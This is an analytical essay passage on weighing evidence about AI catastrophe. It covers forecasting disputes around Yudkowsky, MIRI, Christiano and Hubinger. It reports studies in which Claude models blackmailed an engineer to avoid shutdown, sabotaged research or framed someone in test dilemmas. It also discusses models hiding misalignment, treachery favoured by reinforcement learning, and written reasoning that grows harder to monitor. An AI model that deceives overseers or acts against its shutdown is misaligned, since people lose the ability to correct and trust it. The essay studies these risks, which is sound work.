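Someone who thinks a small group would almost certainly have failed anyway should therefore learn very little from the failure. Yudkowsky's 2008 post on neural networks gives an example. Researchers introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957, and by his count took another seventeen years to find backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust the weights in a network with several layers. The method seemed so obvious to him in hindsight that he would have guessed it took a few hours to find. He concluded that people should start on safety early because mathematical progress is slow. The same history also shows that capable people can miss a fairly simple solution for many years, so a long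 failure is not strong evidence that a problem is beyond them.

How much the failure of MIRI's search for safer approaches should raise its estimate of catastrophe also depends on how likely MIRI thought failure was. Suppose someone at 70% for catastrophe thought that success would lower the risk to 20%. If they gave the search a 20% chance of success, its failure should raise their estimate to about 83%. If they gave it only a 5% chance, the estimate should rise to about 73%. MIRI thought its search would probably not succeed, so the failure shouldn't raise its estimate by much.

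MIRI thinks the work carries over to deep learning because it claims to have picked problems, such as the diamond-making machine, that don't depend on architecture. If every alignment problem contains one of these as a part, then failing to solve that part is a reason for pessimism about all of them. However, training may avoid a problem that a programmer would have to solve. For example, nobody knows how to write a program that can recognise ordinary human kindness, but developers can train a network on examples of it.

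In his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky gave a version of the diamond problem for trained networks, writing that nobody knows how to use rewards and error signals to make a system care about particular things in the world rather than its own inputs. One researcher replied that humans are a counterexample, because they reliably grow up to care about real things such as dogs, food and other people, even though their genes don't contain a solution to the theoretical problem. Another commenter answered that this shows only that learning can produce a mind with goals about the outside world, not that a designer can choose which goals.

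The failure to write a diamond-maximising program is weak evidence that a trained network can't care about real things, but better evidence that developers will struggle to specify exactly what it cares about. To be nearly certain of catastrophe, one must also believe that specifying this only approximately would be fatal, which is a claim about trained networks that the old work did not test.

### The bet MIRI lost

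In 2021 Bensinger published a list of abstract, non-technical reasons not to be maximally pessimistic about alignment. A commenter who had long favoured neural networks replied that MIRI had "bet heavily" against them and "lost on that bet just as heavily".

Bensinger agreed with this in two respects. Yudkowsky had expected approaches that were neither symbolic nor based on neural networks to reach milestones such as mastering Go, and MIRI had spent its effort on alternatives to deep learning. But Bensinger thought neither point was very relevant, because the bet that mattered was MIRI's prediction that deep networks would be too opaque to align. He said MIRI had not lost that bet, since it was as pessimistic as ever about aligning them. He asked the commenter to describe a path to a good outcome using the methods of 2021.

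(MIRI's continued pessimism can't show that the prediction was right, of course. It shows only that MIRI hadn't conceded.)

The commenter argued that data and environment shape a trained system more than its design does, so developers could limit an AI's power by limiting what it learns from. For example, nobody would need to fear an AI that had only ever played Atari games. The commenter also suggested that researchers might work out which brain circuits produce human empathy, imitate them in a network, and test the results in simulations. Bensinger answered that an AI only as well aligned as a person would remove nearly all of the world's existential risk, but he didn't expect anyone to build one in time. By then they were arguing about alignment itself and no longer discussing the lost bet.

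The same commenter put the objection more sharply in a later thread, arguing that MIRI can't defend itself by saying it merely thought other approaches would be safer if those approaches never had a chance of working. On this view, one mistaken theory of intelligence led people both to dismiss neural networks and to draw the standard conclusions about AI risk, so the mistake about neural networks should count against those conclusions.

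### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2021, had a different complaint. He had pressed Yudkowsky for predictions rather than "postdictions", or explanations of past events. Yudkowsky seemed confused about why this mattered to Ngo, who took the confusion as a sign that Yudkowsky's intuitions were less solid than Yudkowsky thought. Ngo accepted that experts can be right without being able to explain why, but he thought they usually have to validate such intuitions by making successful predictions.

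Yudkowsky's response to AlphaGo Zero shows why people disagree about whether deep learning supports his earlier views. DeepMind's 2017 program had a simpler design than its predecessors, learned without studying human games, and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky counted this in his favour, because Hanson had doubted that a better architecture could matter so much compared with accumulated knowledge. A critic would find it odd that he lost money on AlphaGo's progress and then claimed it as support.

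But a result that Yudkowsky would have bet against can still favor his view over Hanson's. Suppose such rapid progress had a 2% chance on Hanson's view and a 10% chance on Yudkowsky's. The result is then five times as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Hanson's. Yudkowsky's explanation that "reality held a more extreme position than I did" is consistent with this.

But the debate had more than two sides. Someone who already expected simple networks to keep improving with more computing power might have given the result a 50% chance. The result favours that person over Yudkowsky by five to one, the same ratio by which it favours Yudkowsky over Hanson. So AlphaGo Zero was good evidence that AI could improve suddenly, but poor evidence for Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence.

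People who have since assessed the debate with Hanson disagree about who was right, partly because they look at different questions. Yudkowsky thinks simple designs have turned out to gain ability even faster than he argued they could. Garfinkel thinks events have supported Hanson on the importance of computing power and data, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* similarly concludes that anyone who believed Yudkowsky would have been extremely surprised by how much computing power the field came to use. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project to give a machine common sense by entering facts by hand.

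### How much one wrong forecast should count

Yudkowsky's defenders have two replies to the argument from his track record. The first is that predicting which method will work is a different skill from predicting whether a powerful system will be safe. The second, from Sabien, is that Yudkowsky always expected his guesses about the route to AI to be unreliable and was confident only about the outcome.

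The other reply is that nearly everybody was wrong. Branwen says he too misjudged when neural networks would succeed, and thinks the only real exception was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who was wrong about other important things. Branwen recalls that in 2008 even the keenest promoters of neural networks had little more to show than programs that could read handwritten digits.

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of each reply. The claim is that Yudkowsky's judgement about the danger is sound, and the evidence is that he was wrong about neural networks.

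If the two judgements share few assumptions, the ratio is close to one. Most well-informed people made the same mistake, so perhaps someone with sound judgement about danger had an 80% chance of making it and someone without it had a 90% chance. But if both judgements come from the same theory of intelligence, a person whose theory was good enough to get the danger right should usually have got the method right too. The chance of the mistake might then be 30% with sound judgement and still 90% without it.

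| Trust before | After the mistake, few shared assumptions | After the mistake, many shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 25% |
| 80% | 78% | 57% |
| 90% | 89% | 75% |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% if Yudkowsky's judgement is sound and 50% if it isn't, and who is 80% confident that it is sound, would have an overall estimate of about 89%. The mistake lowers that estimate to 88% if the judgements share few assumptions and 78% if they share many. For their overall estimate to be 95% after the mistake, they would have needed to start out about 93% confident in his judgement in the first case and about 97% in the second.

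Yudkowsky's neglect of neural networks shares more assumptions with some premises of the argument for catastrophe than with others. He expected a few insights to matter more than computing power, which supported both that neglect and his picture of a small team whose AI suddenly outstrips the world. The mistake should therefore count heavily against that picture, which Garfinkel considers arguably the central premise of the early arguments. It should count much less against the claim that power is useful for most goals, which doesn't depend on how intelligence is achieved. The claim that alignment is difficult falls in between. Someone who underestimated what networks could learn from data may also have underestimated how well they could learn human values, but a network could learn what people value without adopting those values.

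### Deferring to Yudkowsky

Garfinkel draws a broader conclusion from a longer list of mistakes. He recommends giving Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. One of the mistakes dates from 1999, when Yudkowsky, then about twenty, expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. That forecast had nothing to do with neural networks, but Garfinkel thinks it is informative because Yudkowsky was unusually confident that a new technology would soon bring doom, as he is now about AI.

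A habit of overconfidence can affect two forecasts even when they share no assumptions. It is a reason to distrust the size of an estimate more than its direction. If Yudkowsky tends to say 99% when 80% would be right, his readers should still expect catastrophe, but they shouldn't be nearly certain of it.

Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He later explained that newcomers tended to know Yudkowsky's achievements but not his misses, and that he wanted to correct this imbalance. Nearly anyone who has made bold predictions for twenty-five years would look bad in a list of their worst ones, so this list should lower a reader's trust only if it is worse than they would have expected. The examples also overlap, since the forecasts about AI before 2010, the basement team and the small role of computing power all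 rest on much the same theory. A reader who applies a separate ratio of one third to each will count one mistake three times.

Ngo had complained about postdictions, but he thought Garfinkel's essay was badly wrong. He argued that Yudkowsky had been among the first to see that AI risk was a serious problem, and that most people with better records had never made a claim bold enough to turn out wrong. "A mixed track record is the price of entry", he wrote. He recommended correcting Yudkowsky's views for overconfidence and then giving them a good deal of weight. Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without their probabilities deserving unusual weight.

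Ngo also argued that the exact probabilities seldom affect decisions, because an estimate that is double what it should be rarely turns a bad grant into a good one. Another commenter disagreed, citing work to prevent engineered pandemics. Preventing another route to extinction matters in only one future in ten thousand if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but in more than half of futures if the risk from AI is below 50%. Ngo objected that anyone who adopts one of Yudkowsky's estimates should also adopt his low opinion of what more money for AI safety can achieve. But he agreed that Yudkowsky is systematically overconfident and that nobody should adopt his literal credences.

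## Preparing estimates for the next change of architecture

If optimists' confidence depends on how people build AI now, a change of architecture could one day pose the same problem for them that deep learning posed for Yudkowsky and Soares. The host of the podcast Doom Debates was surprised at how capable Anthropic's coding agent had become while staying friendly and open to correction. He interviewed Byrnes about how this should change a person's probability of doom. The answer depends partly on whether a superintelligence would share whatever makes the agent friendly.

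An optimist who is 95% confident that humanity will avoid catastrophe, and who sees a 20% chance of a brain-like superintelligence, must be at least 75% confident that humanity would avoid catastrophe with a brain-like design, by the arithmetic of the first step. The friendliness of language models can justify that confidence only if it has a cause that brain-like designs would share.

### What confidence in alignment rests on

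Today's models give optimists at least three reasons for confidence. The models learned from human writing, they do much of their reasoning in words people can read, and they have improved gradually enough for researchers to study one generation before building the next.

Human writing matters because language models do most of what they do by imitating it. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a model's chance of producing a difficult proof. The chance is 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pre-training on text, 1% after developers reward answers that people like, and 30% after they reward correct answers. Pre-training accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten gained. People who write kindly are usually not plotting anything, so a model that imitates them is probably not plotting anything either.

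Readable reasoning helps developers catch misbehaviour. Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) notes that the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to detect, partly because models put their bad intentions into their written reasoning. This advantage is already shrinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

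Gradual progress gives developers time to learn from weaker systems. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent with at most about thirty person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

The table gives a rough judgement of how three possible changes would affect each ground for confidence.

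| Ground for confidence | Reinforcement learning does most of the work | Reasoning no longer in words | Brain-like design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human writing | Weaker | Largely unaffected | Lost, unless developers add it |
| Readable reasoning | Possibly weaker | Lost | Probably lost |
| Gradual progress | Largely unaffected | Continues, but harder to study | Lost, if Byrnes is right |

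### What reinforcement learning and brain-like designs would change

Byrnes agrees that Claude's apparent niceness is some evidence that current language models are safe. To explain why the niceness might not last, he divides a model's behaviour into nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as incoherence or bad temper.

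Suppose pre-training produces sincere niceness, treacherous niceness, and incoherent or bad-tempered behaviour in the proportions 60, 2 and 38. Developers then reward nice behaviour. This removes the incoherence and bad temper, but it can't separate sincere from treacherous niceness because the two look the same. The ratio of sincere to treacherous niceness is still 30 to 1. Next, developers reward success at tasks by whatever means the model finds, which Byrnes expects to favour treachery. If this makes treacherous behaviour ten times as common relative to sincere behaviour, the ratio falls to 3 to 1, and a quarter of the model's nice behaviour is treacherous.

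The tenfold figure is invented, and Byrnes doesn't know how much of the effect developers could avoid with better-designed tasks. His evidence that the effect has begun is partly theoretical and partly based on reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more. But the example shows why a friendly reply from one model can be stronger evidence of safety than the same reply from another.

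The brain-like AI that Byrnes imagines would not automatically imitate people. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing gets people ice cream, but it wouldn't want to queue unless it already wanted ice cream. Watching people be kind would teach it how kindness works without making it kind. Its wants would come from a reward function, a rule that scores what it does, which programmers would have to write in code.

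The old fear of a machine that follows its goals literally would then return, because it eased only when language models learned from human text what people mean. Nobody yet knows how to write a suitable reward function, but Byrnes thinks one probably exists, because by his estimate human genes build compassion into the brain with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code.

Ryan Greenblatt, whose views Byrnes had criticised, replied that many current safety methods should carry over to a system closer to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned games by reinforcement learning. He named training on human feedback, interpretability (examining a model's internal workings), and control, which limits the damage a misaligned model can do. He also expects developers to use language models as components of any such system. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* similarly thought adding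 a lot of imitation to a brain-like design would probably improve its performance and make progress more gradual.

Byrnes has a good answer about human feedback. In a language model, feedback gently selects among habits that pre-training has already produced, and developers deliberately limit how much it changes the model. In a brain-like AI, reward would have to build the habits from scratch. Greenblatt's case is stronger for control, because restricting what an AI can do doesn't require knowing where its goals came from. An optimist who relies on current methods should therefore estimate separately how well each would carry over to a new architecture.

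### Hubinger's separate estimates

A superintelligence could also be developed from today's language models without keeping the features that make them reassuring. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. He would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those a typical person would reach. But he remains very worried because he thinks developers have not yet encountered the problems that made people expect alignment to be hard.

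One such problem is supervising a system smarter than its supervisors. In November 2025 he thought people could still understand what models did by reviewing it directly, so success at supervising those models was weak evidence about supervising a superintelligence. Another problem is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons. In a talk in early 2024, he gave separate probabilities that each of three parts of training would make this a catastrophic problem.

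| Source of the problem | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone, at sufficient scale | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that selects a misaligned character | 10–15% | No new figure |
| Extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world | 20–25% | No new figure |

Hubinger lowered the first figure because much larger models had still behaved like predictors of text, with no sign of goals. He doesn't combine the figures, but if the problems are independent and each has the middle value of its range, the chance of at least one was initially about 37%. The news about pre-training lowers it only to about 34%. Treating that news as equally reassuring about all three problems, and cutting each figure by the same proportion, would lower it to about 16%.

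He gives reasons not to extend the good news to the other two. A language model can play many characters, and reinforcement learning favours those that do well at the task. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so training favours less capable characters drawn from fiction, whose misbehaviour tends to be obvious. A stronger model could play a superintelligence well, and if that character were misaligned, it might be much better at hiding its misalignment.

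Long tasks are dangerous because they directly reward seeking power. An AI that runs a company for years does better if it gathers money and influence. Training on such tasks could produce an agent with long-term goals, which would have a reason to behave well during training so that developers did not change those goals. Hubinger thought developers had done little training of this kind by late 2025, so the absence of such agents was only weak evidence that the training was safe.

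One reader of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* replied that models start out benign, and that changing this would probably take more selection than reinforcement learning will ever apply. The reader added that current models already show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation. Their behaviour is good evidence against the claim that *any* capable system will be ruthless, but weaker evidence about long tasks, since nobody knows how much selection those would involve.

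### Carry-over within one architecture

Researchers can check how well alignment carries over between tasks in existing models before asking whether it carries over to a new architecture. In 2025 Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, and those of other companies, sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced Claude's failures mainly to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations. In the dilemmas, Claude acted on its own and used tools such as email. Its good behaviour in conversation had failed to carry over to this setting, even though the architecture was the same.

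The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate across the three dilemmas and the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
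| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples very close to the test helped little when they contained only the right action. The advice examples worked far better, even though the person in them faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. But they depended on well-written replies. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

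The model that learned from the advice examples also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Direct training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of such audits. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in situations very unlike the test far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster who had decided in advance to treat a near-zero blackmail rate as reassuring would have trusted Sonnet 4.5 as much as Opus 4.5.

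In a further experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model on documents about the constitution and then applied reinforcement learning. The improvement lasted, but they chose reinforcement learning tasks meant to make the model harmless, which is a much easier test than years of rewards for making money. In a separate project, Anthropic had AI agents work on alignment failures. It acknowledges that it did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the kind of training that worries Hubinger most.

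Lindsey is less encouraging about carry-over in general. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Together with the success of the advice examples, this implies that carry-over depends heavily on the method. Kutasov and colleagues tested only Claude models and say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods will scale. Their results therefore justify more confidence about the next Claude than about a brain-like AI.

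### Writing the estimates down

People can avoid much of the difficulty of judging an old view in hindsight by writing down their conditional estimates now, along with what would change them. *Some of my predictable updates on AI* (2023) does this for seven subjects, including regulation, misuse and alignment research. For each, it states an expectation, what would contradict it, and how large the resulting change of mind should be.

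For example, the post predicts between three and ten significant advances in alignment during 2024. More than ten would call for a substantial revision, and fewer than three for a moderate one. Recording this prediction is much better than having no record, but the post doesn't define a significant advance, and people could disagree about what "moderate" means. A likelihood ratio would be clearer, because anyone could use it to calculate the new estimate.

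The post also warns that committing to a response can make it harder to revise beliefs properly later, because the event may happen in circumstances nobody foresaw. The forecaster can reduce this risk by recording both the number and the reason for each likelihood ratio. If the reason turns out not to apply, they can drop the planned revision and explain why.

Events that are soon enough to check and relevant enough to matter are harder to find. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find some in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants included a sceptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent records, and a concerned group of experts on AI risk. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% in the concerned group.

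The study's two groups of participants, who put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%, looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own figures, learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study either. The odds at 20% are about two hundred times the odds at 0.12%, so a result only two or three times as probable on one view as on the other can't bring the groups close to agreement.

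### Christiano and Yudkowsky's search for a bet

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar difficulty in November 2021. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, because many people would already be working on anything worth a lot of money. Yudkowsky expected the parts of general intelligence to come together at some point, and AI to improve quickly from then on.

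Christiano offered to bet on almost any question about machine learning. Yudkowsky replied that whenever he proposed an event, he was told that the present world was too different from the conditions Christiano's view applied to. He also admitted that he could draw few predictions from his own view, since it implies that most of the future is hard to predict. One event he thought more likely on Christiano's view was the world economy doubling in four years at some point before the world ends, but Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet against that until the world was about to end.

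Yudkowsky and Christiano got one partial test from EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play. Yudkowsky first suggested that it might falsify Christiano's view outright. Then an outside estimate put the improvement over the earlier method at about fourfold, and Christiano guessed that the previous two improvements had been about fourfold and twofold. DeepMind published similar results soon afterwards, so an outside group had not pulled far ahead. Yudkowsky agreed that Christiano had won a point.

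Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal between 2022 and 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put his own probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more. They staked credibility instead of money. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

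Yudkowsky's forecast gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano's did, so someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now trust Yudkowsky's twice as much. If no AI had won gold, they should have favoured Christiano's by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. A forecaster who gives an unlikely event a somewhat higher probability gains a lot if it happens and loses little if it doesn't, so one such success is weak evidence of better judgement overall.

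Christiano had also said beforehand that if an AI won a gold medal, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a sudden takeoff in AI's abilities from 30% to about 50%. Conservation of expected evidence then required him to lower both estimates slightly if no AI won. Since he gave a gold medal an 8% chance, his probability of a sudden takeoff should in that case have fallen from 30% to about 28%.

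He also said that a surprise in automated theorem proving would reveal little about progress in crowded fields, the main subject of the dispute, because few people had worked on theorem proving. He thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods, and each had spent only a short time on his forecast. The bet also did not test whether a system that wins gold would have acceptable goals. Someone who concludes from the result that superintelligence will come sooner or more suddenly may raise their estimate of catastrophe, but the result is no evidence about which architecture is easier to align.

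### A record for one reader

Suppose a reader in December 2026 considers two ways people might build superintelligence. A *text-based* system descends from today's language models and still gets most of its behaviour from human writing. A *reward-based* system, which may be brain-like, gets most of its behaviour from reinforcement learning. For simplicity, the reader assumes superintelligence will be one of the two, although a fuller record would give some probability to designs nobody has thought of.

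For each architecture, the reader chooses an experiment that somebody could finish by the end of 2028 and a result that would count against the current estimate:

- **Text-based:** Researchers give a model alignment training that works, then train it extensively on long tasks such as running a business. The result that would count against a low estimate is that more than half of the improvement disappears, as measured in situations unlike those in training.
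- **Reward-based:** Researchers train small agents without human text, using a reward function designed to make them care about others. The result that would count against a high estimate is that the agents still avoid harming others when harm would pay and they have no sign that anyone is watching.

| | Text-based | Reward-based |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 70% | 30% |
| Catastrophe if people build it this way | 15% | 60% |
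| Chance of the result if catastrophe would follow | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of the result if it wouldn't | 20% | 30% |
| Estimate after seeing the result | 35% | 33% |
| Estimate if the experiment finds the opposite | 8% | 66% |

The reader's overall estimate is the weighted average, 28.5%. It rises to about 42% if the improvement disappears in the text-based model, and falls to about 20% if the small reward-based agents behave well. Both updated estimates assume that each result bears on only one architecture and doesn't affect the weights. A reader who thinks that the loss of alignment in a language model would also suggest greater risk from reward-based systems would need to write down a second likelihood ratio for it. If nobody runs an experiment, the estimate it was meant to test doesn't change.

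The record also limits how the reader can use ordinary good news. Another friendly chatbot might lower the 15% a little, but to lower the 60% too, the reader would have to explain why friendliness learned from human text is evidence about a system that didn't learn from human text.

The weights need their own test. One test could be whether a reward-based system outperforms language models across many fields with far less computing power. The reader might judge that result four times as probable if superintelligence is going to be reward-based as if it isn't. Seeing it would then raise the weight on reward-based systems from 30% to about 63%. The estimates of catastrophe for each kind of architecture would stay at 15% and 60%, but the overall estimate would rise from 28.5% to about 43%.
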